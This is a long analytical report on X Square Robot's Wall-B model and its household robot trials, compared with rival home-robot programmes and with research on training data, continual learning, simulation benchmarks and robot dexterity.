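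X Square has released very little about what the robots have done in homes. In June, X Square Robot (2026) said that since May its robots had been living with families as "household companions" and responding to a broader range of everyday needs than the cleaning service does. In that release, the company did not give the number of families, list the chores, say how often an employee had to step in, or name the model the robots run. In an August release, it repeated that the programme had begun in May but added no results.

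By late August, the first robots had been in homes for about three months, long enough for three full stays in a row. X Square should know which chores the robots finished and how often they needed help. It may be keeping the results private because of its planned stock market listing, or to protect the families. Neither reason would prevent it from publishing the number of homes or the average number of interventions per day.

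No family, reporter or outside researcher seems to have published an account of one of these stays. In November, when both home programmes had been running for months, Zhige Jianwen wrote that Wang and his team had to use their products to prove that their model could cope with everyday life at home.

### Whether X Square kept its 35-day promise

X Square said in April that Wall-B robots would enter homes by 25 May, and in June that robots had been living with families since May. It probably kept the promise in the narrowest sense, by putting at least one robot in one home by that date. This was well within its ability, since its cleaning robots had been visiting homes since March. But the only evidence is the company's word, and it has given only the month the robots moved in, not the day.

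The broader promise was that these robots would be useful, and there is no public evidence that X Square kept it. Wang had hoped for a robot that could do most of the housework from its first day. The only home robots reporters have watched could do a small part of it, slowly, and were probably running an older model. Wall-B may be much better. If it is, the families who have lived with it could confirm that, and X Square could let reporters visit them.

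### What Wall-B did in August

The clearest public evidence about Wall-B since its launch comes from the World Robot Conference in Beijing, where X Square Robot (2026) credited several demonstrations to the model. In a mock home, two wheeled humanoids responded to spoken commands, moved between rooms, avoided obstacles, tidied household items, fetched objects, watered plants and cleaned out cat litter. Wen, who visited the stand, also reported seeing the company's robots do chores such as folding clothes, and put the number of different chores at several dozen.

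This was a wider range of chores than the cleaning service offers, and the robots took requests by voice. But X Square had furnished the rooms itself and could practise in them beforehand. Neither the company nor Wen says how many attempts failed or whether anyone was helping the robots remotely.

In another demonstration, a robot used a five-fingered hand with 22 independent joint movements to unpack an electric fan while the box partly blocked the camera's view. It opened the packaging, pulled the fan out of the narrow space, stood it on a table, switched it on and checked with its cameras that it was running. The check is the step most relevant to housework, because it can let a robot notice a failure before its owner does.

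A separate two-armed system arranged flowers, as a robot had done at the launch in April, but under harder conditions. Visitors asked for a colour, and the system picked out matching flowers and put them in a vase. According to X Square, it replanned its movements when the basket or the vase moved during the task. Adjusting to such changes is good evidence that a robot isn't replaying a recorded path, but it doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

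X Square published proper numbers only for parcel sorting. The Wall-B system sorted 10,000 parcels in 5 hours, 14 minutes and 1 second, an average of 1,911 an hour. This was slightly faster than in its one-hour livestream earlier in the month, when it sorted 1,816, so the longer run partly addresses the objection that one hour is little evidence of endurance. X Square didn't report how many parcels went to the wrong place. Parcel sorting is also much closer to factory work than to housework.

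### Other companies' robots in homes

Most of the programmes run by X Square's competitors are also small or rely on a lot of human help.

| Company | What households get | Price | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Square, with 58.com | Three-hour visit with a human cleaner | 149 yuan | About 200 households or over 400 orders by early June |
| X Square | Robot stays for up to a month | None found | None found |
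| GigaAI | Home trial | Free | 100 places planned |
| 1X | Robot to buy or rent | $20,000, or $499 a month | None found |
| Weilai Buyuan | Robot to rent | 3,000 yuan a month | Over 500 homes |

GigaAI, a Chinese company, unveiled its SeeLight S1 home robot in Wuhan on 20 May. Wu Yili (武一力, 2026) watched one work in a 150-square-metre apartment on 5 June for the China News Service report *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验*. When asked for bread and microwaved chicken wings, the robot put the food on the table in under eight minutes. It could do seven household tasks, including washing dishes and folding clothes. Heating food alone took more than ten steps, and GigaAI had trained the robot on each step more than a thousand times.

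Wu wrote that the first 100 robots were already in residential communities for testing. But the apartment was a model home, and Shen and Du reported that the robots there had learned their chores during almost a month of training on site, which a family can't normally offer. GigaAI may therefore be less far ahead of X Square than Wu's account suggests. It planned to open 100 free trial places in the third quarter (autumn, according to AFP) to real households with elderly people, children or pets. No results from those trials seem to be public yet. GigaAI's project manager, Shang Dengke, expected household robots to reach ordinary families in three to five years.

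The American company 1X sells its humanoid, Neo, directly to households. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reported that preorders opened in October 2025, with a six-month minimum for renters. In a test by a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, Neo did none of its tasks autonomously. For complicated jobs such as vacuuming, owners had to let a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset control the robot and see through its cameras. Those details are more than a year old, and Neo may do more on its own now. 1X was at least open about the human help, and by charging for Neo it is testing whether people want a home robot enough to pay for one.

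Shanghai-based Weilai Buyuan (未来不远) may have the strongest evidence that people in China will pay for home robots. Its co-founder Shen Luyi told Hu (胡, 2026), in *WAIC观察｜机器人进家*, that more than 500 households were paying to use its robots. The rent is about $440 a month, roughly 20 times the price of one X Square visit. The robots mainly keep children company and watch over elderly people who live alone, and do little housework beyond tidying toys and clothes. At the same exhibition in July, staff from two other Chinese robot makers, Fourier and Spirit AI, told Hu that the household chores their robots performed were only demonstrations and that they had no plans to enter homes yet.

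Unlike X Square, the American company Figure AI has published a success rate for its robots in unfamiliar homes. In September, it reported testing them on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes it had never used for training. The robots completed the whole task in about 56% of attempts, according to Gong's article in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (龚文静, 2026). If each attempt were independent, a household that asked for two such chores would get both done about 31% of the time. Liu Shaoshan, who heads the embodied AI centre at a Shenzhen robotics institute, told Gong that the result showed real progress in handling unfamiliar homes, but still needed independent confirmation and fell well short of commercial reliability.

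## Whether work in homes teaches robots faster

Wang Qian wants robots in homes early because he expects the work to improve them. A factory robot that repeats one action 10,000 times makes 10,000 nearly identical recordings. He argues that 10,000 actions in homes would all be different, and that a general model needs that variety. In his 2025 interview with KrASIA, well before the Wall-B launch, he had already said that factories were too closed and structured to be ideal for training general models. He called humanoids doing repetitive factory work "a PR stunt", because older machines often meet a factory's demands for speed and accuracy better.

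In the same interview, Wang expected customers to start paying for robots within a year or two, but thought household robots would take three to five years, which means 2028 to 2030. Sending robots into homes in 2026 fits that forecast better if the first ones are there mainly to learn. According to Euronews' *China tests AI robot cleaners in homes* (2026), engineers on the cleaning service said they were testing the robots to gather data for future systems and didn't present them as a finished product.

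The eventual market could justify a long wait. Jungco (2026), in *China's Wall-B Robot Can Pick Up Trash*, repeats Wang's estimate that household labour accounts for roughly 20% of GDP. But most housework is unpaid, so it doesn't count towards GDP. The estimate measures how much work there is, and families would probably pay a robot company for only part of it.

### The case for factories

Factories and warehouses will pay for robots now. The logistics company GXO plans to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, and to pay for them as a service, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). A robot company with such income can build more robots and collect more data without asking its investors for more money.

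Progress is also easier to measure in a warehouse than in a home. Engineers can check whether each parcel reached the conveyor, so they can learn within hours whether a new model is better than the last one. In a home, people disagree about what a tidy table looks like, and the mess changes every day.

Slowness also matters less in a mail centre, where a robot working at half a person's speed can still be useful because it can work all night. *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations* (Luo, 2026) reports that robots on trial at one centre feed 800 parcels an hour onto the sorting lines. The centre wants 1,600 by the second quarter of 2027, which would nearly match human workers.

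X Square has gone into parcel sorting itself. In July, X Square Robot (2026) said its sorting system could process more than 1,200 parcels an hour, with fewer than 3% going round again. In the livestream on 12 August, Wall-B controlled a fixed six-axis arm that handled 1,816 parcels in an hour. X Square Robot (2026) afterwards reported an accuracy above 98%, which allows for up to about 36 mistakes. By the end of August, the company said Wall-B was working on a live sorting line.

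Wang's remark about a PR stunt doesn't quite apply to X Square's parcel work. He was talking about humanoids that repeat a task, while X Square uses an arm without a body to handle parcel piles that are all different. The company promotes its "purpose-built approach" of matching the machine to the job. But its parcel business supports the other side's main point, that a robot model becomes useful in structured places first.

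### How much data the home visits produce

A robot that worked for all of a three-hour visit and took six minutes per task, as one did with Yicai's four books, would complete 30 tasks. If all 400 orders that Yicai reported in May led to visits, they would yield 12,000 tasks. Even WALL-OSS-0.5, a small model, used more than a million trajectories (recordings of a robot doing a task or part of one) in each epoch, or pass through its training data. The home visits would add about 1% to that.

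This estimate assumes that the robot never waits and that every recording is usable, which makes it higher. It may still be too low, because X Square cuts long recordings into shorter ones. If the four books counted as four trajectories, the share would be nearly 5%. Nobody outside the company knows how much data Wall-B itself used.

X Square said in July that it had served more than 1,000 households. At 30 tasks each, 1,000 households make 30,000 tasks, or 3% of a million. AFP had reported about 200 households on 11 June, so the service would have needed to add about 19 a day. In May it was offering only eight appointments a day, according to People's Daily Online's *Human-robot cleaning service enters over 100 homes in China* (2026). Either the service expanded very quickly or AFP's figure was out of date. At three hours each, 1,000 visits would total 3,000 hours, while WALL-OSS-1.0 was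 trained on several hundred thousand hours of movement.

A robot performs actions much faster when sorting parcels than when working in homes. At the robot conference in August, Wall-B sorted 10,000 parcels in just over five hours, nearly as many actions as the estimate gives for 400 home visits. If only volume mattered, parcel sorting would be a better way for X Square to collect training data than home visits.

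### Whether variety can outweigh volume

The best-known evidence that variety matters more comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). Researchers in Beijing and Shanghai collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. They trained robots to pour water and to put a computer mouse on its mat, then tested them in places and with objects the robots had never seen. Performance followed a rough power law, in which each doubling of the number of training places and objects had about the same proportional effect.

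More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 combinations of place and object, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per combination, according to the summary in *HubEgo-100K* (2026). The researchers used the same approach for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new places.

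This is encouraging for X Square, because a robot that does a few things in each of hundreds of homes collects data in almost the ideal pattern. But the method teaches one task at a time. At 1,600 demonstrations each, Wang's 10,000 actions would require 16 million demonstrations if practice at one action didn't help with any other. A general model should need far fewer, though nobody knows how many. The estimated 12,000 tasks from home visits would provide an average of about one example per action.

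*π0.5* (2025) reports an experiment closer to X Square's situation. Physical Intelligence trained versions of its VLA on household recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of different samples the same. It then tested them in mock homes on putting dishes in a sink, packing a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well as one trained in the test homes.

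π0.5's full training data included about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes, along with recordings of fixed arms in a wider range of homes. X Square's 400 visits would amount to 1,200 hours with a wheeled robot, possibly in 400 different homes. On this comparison, the cleaning service is a much more serious source of data than its 1% share suggests, and this is the best evidence for Wang's plan.

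Two details make the comparison less favourable. In the final stage of training, Physical Intelligence kept only successful recordings below a certain length, which might exclude one of a robot taking six minutes over four books. The company also found that a version trained only on recordings of wheeled robots in homes, from the 104 locations, did much worse than one that also used fixed arms, laboratory recordings and other data.

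Results from simulation are mixed. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports that going from 100 simulated scenes to 10,000 raised a robot's success with unfamiliar camera angles from 27% to 43%, a slow gain of eight points for each tenfold increase. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports that adding simulated environments while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000 had little effect on how well the robot picked things up. The researchers suspect that differences in the shapes of objects and the ways of handling them matter more than new backgrounds. Each environment also contained several rooms, so even the smaller sets had a lot of visual variety.

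Evidence from film of people at work suggests the opposite. *EgoVerse* (2026) reports that, for a fixed amount of footage, a wider range of scenes improved results more reliably than a wider range of people did.

Varied data probably matters more than the amount of data at first, as long as the model sees each chore often enough to learn it. The first hundred homes should help the model far more than another hundred hours in the same room. The thousandth home will add much less unless the robot does something new there, and X Square's cleaning robots do the same few chores at every visit.

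### Recording housework without a robot

A company can also collect data in homes without sending a robot. X Square has one of the better tools for this, a wearable recorder described in *XRZero-G0* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026). A person wears a virtual-reality headset and a backpack computer and does the chore with a pair of grippers like a robot's. Cameras on the head and wrists film the work while the headset tracks the grippers to within about four millimetres.

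Software then removes blurred images and rejects movements that the robot's joints couldn't make. Engineers replay a sample on a real robot to check that it completes the task. Up to 85% of the recordings remain. X Square has used the device to collect more than 2,000 hours of recordings covering 3,000 tasks, and the training data for WALL-OSS-0.5 included recordings made with it.

A simple task took 15 seconds with the wearable device and 35 seconds when a person moved one set of arms to control another. At the peak rate of 93.2 recordings an hour, one person could make 12,000 in about 129 hours, or a little over three working weeks.

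| Source | Recordings or actions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 400 home visits (estimate) | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| XRZero-G0 at its peak rate | 12,000 | 129 |
| Wall-B sorting parcels in August | 10,000 | 5.2 |

Six minutes of a robot tidying books may contain several times as much activity as one recording at the peak rate, which lasts less than 40 seconds. But a home visit needs a robot, a cleaner and an engineer, while one person can use the wearable device.

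The recordings also help train robots. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 500 recordings made by controlling a robot and another on 500 wearable recordings plus 50 from the robot. Both models succeeded at folding towels 87.5% of the time and at picking up bananas 75% of the time. In another test, adding 500 wearable recordings to the 500 from the robot raised the success rate for putting a flower in a vase from 50% to 75%.

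X Square says a wearable recording costs a twentieth as much as a robot recording, and the paper's summary claims a twentyfold saving for the mixture. That claim is too high because the 50 robot recordings still cost the full amount. If a robot recording costs one unit, the mixture costs 75 units (50 for the robot recordings and 25 for the 500 wearable ones), compared with 500 units for robot recordings alone. The saving is therefore nearly sevenfold.

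X Square Robot has tools besides teleoperation and exoskeletons. In September it added TwinDEX, a pair of matching three-fingered hands, one for a person to wear and one for a robot. In October it released X2Real, a set of 44 simulated tasks for testing models. Scores in the simulation correlated with scores on real robots at 0.84, so engineers can compare models without using a robot for each test.

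None of these tools records a home robot's own mistakes. A person wearing grippers won't spend minutes failing to find a shoe cabinet, as one cleaning robot reportedly did. Failures like that show what the model can't do, which is probably the most valuable thing X Square learns from its visits. The company could then send people with wearable recorders to collect the missing examples. For this, X Square would need a few robots in a wide range of homes rather than a thousand doing the same chores.

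### Sending the data back

Robots can learn from their work in two ways. In the first, they send recordings to the company, engineers retrain a shared model, and every robot receives the new version. X Square's cleaning service works this way. Li Ziwen, a manager at 58.com, told People's Daily Online that after each task the robot uploads anonymized data to a platform that trains the model. The booking page mentions the data collection, according to Hu.

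Li, whose company sells the service, said the robot took over ten minutes to pick up a towel in its first test in a home, could wipe a table by itself a week later, and by May could fold clothes and deal with pet waste. X Square was also collecting data elsewhere during those weeks, so Li's account doesn't show how much of the apparently rapid improvement came from the home visits.

Research shows that a shared model can improve a great deal this way. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment with up to 96 robots and five tasks. People first taught the robots by demonstration and correction. The robots then worked by themselves, and people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back.

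When a robot failed, a computer took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt and searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The model then trained more heavily on what the successful robots did at those moments. It never copied the failed movements, which were used only to find the parts of the task that needed more practice.

This raised the success rate for packaging a phone, a task with many steps, from 79.2% to 98.3%. That is about 2 failures in 120 attempts, down from 25. The researchers ran the tests on two robots that hadn't contributed any data, so the improvement carried over to other machines. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a related system that improves one general model across several tasks, using both old recordings and new experience from working robots.

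This is strong evidence for the data loop X Square wants, but it comes from conditions much closer to a factory than to a home. Many robots attempted the same task, and people judged every attempt and reset the scene. A family won't reset the scene so that the robot can try again.

### Whether Wall-B can teach itself

X Square claims that Wall-B also learns by changing itself. At the launch, Wang Hao said that after a failure the robot adjusts its approach and tries again, and if it succeeds, it writes that experience directly into the model's parameters. According to Qing Shan, this requires no retraining by engineers, no new data from people and no return to the laboratory. Wang Hao compared the process to learning to use chopsticks, where each drop improves a person's control. He called this ability the most fundamental difference between Wall-B and existing VLAs.

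X Square has released no test of this ability, and there are good reasons to doubt that it works as described. One is that a network uses the same parameters for many skills, so a change that helps it with drawers can make it worse at folding towels. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues measured it in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) by training π0.5 on real-robot tasks one after another. After five one-armed tasks, its average score was 31.4 out of 100, compared with 86.9 for models trained on each task separately. Its score on the second task had fallen to zero.

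Mixing old recordings into the new training can remedy this forgetting. Zhu and colleagues raised the average to 97.2 this way, and in their tests, storing 2% of the recordings was enough to prevent forgetting on average. A home robot could do the same if it stored a sample of its old training data and had enough computing power to train on it. X Square hasn't said whether Wall-B does this.

Forgetting may also be less severe in some conditions. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that these models resist forgetting better than expected. Zhu and colleagues object that the evidence comes from simulations, where the tasks are too alike and may overlap with what the models learned in pretraining. A home is more like their real-robot test, since a home robot might switch from handling shoes to handling cat litter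 within minutes.

A robot that teaches itself must also judge whether each attempt succeeded. Suppose its judgement is right 90% of the time. If it completes 50 of 100 attempts at a chore, it will recognise 45 successes and mistake 5 failures for successes, so a tenth of the examples it learns from will be wrong. If it completes only 10 of 100 attempts at a harder chore, it will recognise 9 successes and mistake 9 failures for successes. Half the examples will then be wrong, on the kind of chore where it most needs to learn. In the fleet experiment, people judged whether attempts had succeeded.

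Letting each robot change its own model would also leave X Square with 100 different models to test and repair after a month in 100 homes. A skill that one robot had learned, such as opening a stiff drawer, would be hard to transfer to the others, and the next company-wide update might erase it. Some differences are useful, since each family keeps its slippers in a different place, but a robot can store that kind of fact in an ordinary file.

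*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X Square's researchers, describes a robot that learns a new task from one video of a person doing it, without any change to the model's parameters. The model works out how far the robot has got in the task, predicts what the robot's cameras should see next, and derives the movement from that prediction. The robot succeeded in 62% of attempts at new tasks and took an average of 29 seconds to learn each skill. X Square's earlier open model, WALL-OSS, reached 56% after fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of each task, which took hours.

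The robot keeps the video and looks it up when it has to do the task again. Its old skills stay intact because the model doesn't change. By contrast, after fine-tuning on a new task, WALL-OSS kept only 43% of its earlier performance on seven familiar tasks, and π0.5 kept 20%. The stored videos don't show how hard to squeeze, however, and similar tasks may become hard to tell apart as the collection grows. The method also needs a person to demonstrate the task, whereas Wall-B supposedly learns from its own success.

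Wall-B may work in a similar way. Wang Hao also spoke of a memory like the brain's, and a robot could store recordings of its successes and consult them later. That would be useful and much safer, but it wouldn't change the model's parameters, as he said Wall-B does. If Wall-B does rewrite its parameters without losing old skills, X Square had solved in April a problem that its researchers were still working around in July. The company could check this by comparing the parameter files on a robot before and after a month with a family, provided it sent no updates in between. If the files were identical, the robot hadn't learned in the way Wang Hao described.

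## Whether the brain or the hands hold home robots back

A robot can only learn chores that its body can do, but Wang Qian said at the launch that the hardware was largely in place. Machines can walk on two legs, and dexterous hands and force-controlled joints exist. Because robots still fail at ordinary chores, he concludes, in a statement quoted by Li, that "the bottleneck for robots today is not the physical body, but intelligence."

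This argument is incomplete, because a part can exist without being good enough for housework or without being on the robot that does it. The robot that folded trousers in a Beijing flat had what AFP called "two mechanical claws", not the five-fingered hands that X Square also makes. Christoforos Mavrogiannis of the University of Michigan told AFP that many companies were working on better hands and on autonomy for them, but that "we don't have that yet". Zhou Di, a senior engineer at China's Ministry of Science and Technology, said in Hu's report that home robots had much room for improvement in both hardware and algorithms.

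Mavrogiannis and Zhou may well be right that both the brain and the hands need work, but their remarks don't show which matters more. To find out, an experimenter has to change the brain and keep the body the same, or the reverse.

### Putting a person in control

Teleoperation offers the strongest support for Wang's view because it replaces the robot's model with a human brain but keeps the same body. If a person can do a chore through the robot's cameras and arms, the body is good enough for that chore, and a robot that fails at it on its own needs a better model. If the person fails, the cause is less clear, because the problem may be clumsy controls rather than the body.

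The largest test of this kind took place in simulation. BEHAVIOR is a benchmark of household tasks in simulated homes, and Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) gave competitors 20,000 recordings of people doing 100 of those tasks by teleoperation. The tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulated robot, which has wheels, two arms and grippers that only open and close. The operators took just under six minutes per task on average.

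So a robot doesn't need fingers for a wide range of housework, at least in a simulator. But the organizers presumably chose tasks the robot could do, and simulated motors don't overheat or wear out. A simulator also simplifies what happens when a gripper touches something wet, soft or greasy.

Teleoperation in real homes gives Wang less support. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a robotics blog post from around the time preorders opened for 1X's Neo, mentions a test in which Neo took five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. A human operator controlled Neo throughout, so a better model wouldn't have helped, though better controls might have.

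In X Square's own measurements, a person wearing robot-style grippers did a simple task in less than half the time that a person steering a robot's arms needed. A human did the thinking in both cases, so more than half of the time spent steering the robot came from working through its controls and arms.

In a shirt-folding test, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model did about as well as experienced people controlling the same arms. The comparison therefore gives no reason to attribute the remaining failures to the model alone. Better grippers, better controls or more practice might prevent them.

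### Changing the model and keeping the robot

Larchenko and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on all 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, but it did badly on many of them. For 14 tasks, they had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, control the same simulated robot instead.

Astra first practised each task in scenes that the test didn't use. It could save the scene before a difficult step, try the step, check whether it had worked, and return to the saved scene. It could also study recordings of people doing the task. When a step worked, Astra recorded the exact commands. During the test, it couldn't save or restore scenes. It used camera images with depth measurements to send one goal at a time, such as a position for the gripper, and an ordinary controller calculated how to move the joints.

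Astra met an average of 63.9% of each task's goals, compared with 10.8% for the VLA. On installing smoke detectors, Astra scored 100% and the VLA 10%. Astra had no sensor data on when the gripper touched something or how hard it was squeezing, so these tasks evidently needed better software much more than a sense of touch.

The team chose the 14 tasks partly because Astra had done better on them in trials, which exaggerates its advantage. Astra was also very slow, typically taking 38 minutes per attempt, about 17 times as long as the simulated events. The simulator paused while Astra chose its next action, but objects in a real home would keep moving.

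Real robots have also improved a lot without new bodies. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, compares two models on 12 tabletop tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The researchers' model succeeded in 57.9% of attempts and π0.5 in 26.7%.

They also had a robot make pour-over coffee, which requires seating a filter on a cup. If one edge of the filter slips below the rim, pushing down harder only wedges it. When the robot failed at one filter step and tried again with its usual model, it succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts. The team then added a small network that took account of what the robot had just done, and 94 of 100 attempts succeeded. At a second filter step, the number rose from 8 to 82. The gripper could already seat the filter, but the robot had lacked a good way to change its approach after a mistake.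 This is the best real-robot evidence for Wang's claim.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra has also controlled real robots. With a pair of AgileX arms, it succeeded in all 14 trials of 12 tasks, including folding a towel, folding a T-shirt and inserting a flower. On a wheeled two-armed robot, it failed both attempts to put flowers in a basket, and on a third machine it completed 9 of 23 searches. One or two trials per task are too few to establish reliability, but they show that existing arms can fold a T-shirt.

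The word "brain" covers both making useful decisions about a task and controlling a robot's movements reliably, and Astra is much better at the first. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot maker Galbot found that Astra could correct a robot that was going for the wrong object, but struggled to coordinate the fingers around an object when it controlled a robot hand directly. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) cites another evaluation that found the same pattern of good understanding and limited precision.

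### Where the 88% failure rate comes from

Jungco ended a report on the Wall-B launch by saying that humanoid robots still fail roughly 88% of household tasks, citing Stanford's AI Index. The number is real, but it doesn't come from humanoids in homes or from Wall-B.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) took its figure on household robots from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which the best team fully completed 12.4% of its attempts and failed the other 87.6%. The test covered 50 tasks in 10 hidden variations each, so the winning model succeeded in about 62 of 500 attempts, all of them in a simulator and with a wheeled robot. Stanford's own summary, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), probably started the confusion between simulated and real tasks by saying that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks".

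Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the task. Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge* describes some tasks as almost solved, but the model failed all ten attempts at others.

The result was already several months old when Jungco wrote, and it is now badly out of date. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results of the 2026 challenge, which ended in November.

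| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Time limit, compared with the human average | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Tasks fully completed by the winner | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Tasks fully completed by the runner-up | 11.4% | 41.2% |
| Goals achieved by the winner, with partial credit | 26.0% | 68.3% |

The best system's failure rate has therefore fallen from about 88% to 52%. Easier tasks don't fully explain the drop. Even with less time, the system that He and colleagues built completed 38.1% of attempts at the public variations of the 50 tasks from 2025, compared with 11.2% for the previous year's winner.

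The simulated robot was the same type in both years, so nearly all of this improvement must have come from software. The first model by He and colleagues completed 21.3% of tasks. Specialized training for groups of tasks and for skills such as picking and placing, better tracking of progress, and other changes raised the rate to 40.9%. The figure rose to 79.5% when they counted a variation as solved if any of their past runs had completed it. This count is generous, but it shows that the robot's body could do most of the tasks and that the model did them inconsistently.

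Small error rates also compound over long chores. Stanford HAI reports that the best method on RLBench, a simulated test of short tasks such as stacking objects, succeeds 89.4% of the time. If a robot completed each step of a ten-step chore at that rate, it would finish the chore only about a third of the time, assuming the steps were independent.

The model was responsible for most failures of dexterity in BEHAVIOR, though a failed grasp can look like a hardware problem. People had completed the same tasks with the same grippers. Larchenko and colleagues labelled the causes of failure on ten tasks that their models attempted in both years, splitting failures that had several causes between them. Mistakes in the order of steps fell by about half, from 13.0 to 6.7. Failures of dexterity, usually inaccurate picking or placing, went from 29.8 to 32.2 and probably account for about half of the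 remaining failures.

BEHAVIOR is good evidence that software held robots back in simulation, and that the software is improving quickly. BEHAVIOR can't show that real hands are good enough, because simulated hands never get slippery or break.

### The case for touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built robots for homes, factories and warehouses, argues against relying on better models in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He says AI succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already had good ways to record and prepare that data. Speech systems, for example, used methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve the parts of a sound that people need. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so companies that train robots on videos of human hands leave out much of what makes those hands skilful.

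The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before dropping it.

Brooks's best evidence is a pair of videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. Her brain, muscles and eyes were unchanged, so the experiment isolates the effect of touch better than most robot tests do.

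But she did light the match. Losing touch made her slow and clumsy, which is also how most people describe home robots. Unlike a robot trained without touch, though, she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

Brooks also doubts the hands themselves. He says no one has built jointed fingers with enough strength, robustness and working life for industrial use, which is why simple two-jawed grippers still dominate. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they aren't humanoids. That doesn't weaken the evidence about touch.

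*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* replies that robot makers already know they need touch. Figure's newest robot at the time, Figure 03, had touch sensors in its hands, and Neo could estimate forces from the tendons that move its joints. A wrist camera can also show when a cup is slipping or a sponge is bending. The post concedes that operators can't easily feel what the robot feels, which makes good touch data hard to collect by teleoperation. It proposes reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error and can use its own touch readings without a person having to feel them.

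This is a good reply to the claim that robots will never learn to use touch, but installing a sensor is much easier than learning to use it. X Square says Wall-B learned from touch data from the start of training, which would be unnecessary if cameras were enough, so the company is closer to Brooks on this point than Wang's slogan suggests.

Results from touch-equipped hands are promising but narrow. DSIAC's *Highly dexterous robot hand can operate in the dark just like humans* describes an earlier research hand that could work without vision. In 2025, the Chinese company Sharpa showed a robot with touch sensors dealing blackjack while a person controlled it. By the logic of the teleoperation test, this supports Wang, since the hand could handle cards when a human brain directed it. In Galbot's tests with robot hands in September 2026, a combination of Astra and a trained model succeeded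 in five of ten trials. X Square's August demonstration, in which a five-fingered hand unpacked a fan, also suggests that fingers are becoming useful. But Brooks's warning applies to it, because a hand that does one job well in a video may do little else.

### An error of 0.1 millimetres

At the launch, Wang said robots that can run a marathon still struggle with housework because handling objects requires more precision. A running robot mainly deals with gravity, which stays constant, but an error of just 0.1 millimetres can ruin a handling task, according to Aaj News' *After running and dancing, Chinese robot firms target household chores* (2026). To address this, X Square trained Wall-B on data from more than 100 households, including homes with pets and clutter.

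An error that small is an odd example to use in arguing for a better brain. If a robot's arm is 70 centimetres long, an error of one hundredth of a degree at the shoulder moves the hand by about 0.12 millimetres. The joints alone can therefore use up all of the allowed error, and no model can remove the looseness in a gear.

Low image resolution is also a problem. Larchenko and colleagues' VLA received images 224 pixels wide. If an image shows one metre of a table, each pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres. Even in a close view from the wrist, 10 centimetres across, each pixel covers almost half a millimetre. A model can't reliably correct an error that barely shows in its images, although it can sometimes locate an edge more finely than a single pixel.

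People can't place a plug to within 0.1 millimetres by eye either. They bring it roughly to the socket, feel where it catches, and let their fingers give way as it slides in. The Robot Report makes the general point that rich sensing lets a robot work with less precise moving parts. Wang's example therefore suggests that a robot first needs touch, then joints that yield under resistance, and then a model that can use both. The force-controlled joints on his list would help, so the example only partly contradicts him.

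Most chores need far less precision than this. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, estimates that robots trained by demonstration work to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which he considers fine for folding towels. Astra's early tools in BEHAVIOR estimated positions from ordinary images and missed objects by centimetres, so the team switched to depth measurements. Separately, letting the controller correct each movement as it happened brought unobstructed movements to within 0.83 millimetres of their targets. That is about eight times Wang's limit, yet Astra achieved most of its goals. However, the simulator's depth readings were almost perfect, and a real depth camera is much less accurate.

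### Which chores need what

Neither explanation fits all housework. The table matches chores to the obstacle that seems most important for each.

| Chore | Main obstacle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Putting away shoes, toys and books | Model | Simple grippers are enough, but the robot has to decide where things go and recover from mistakes |
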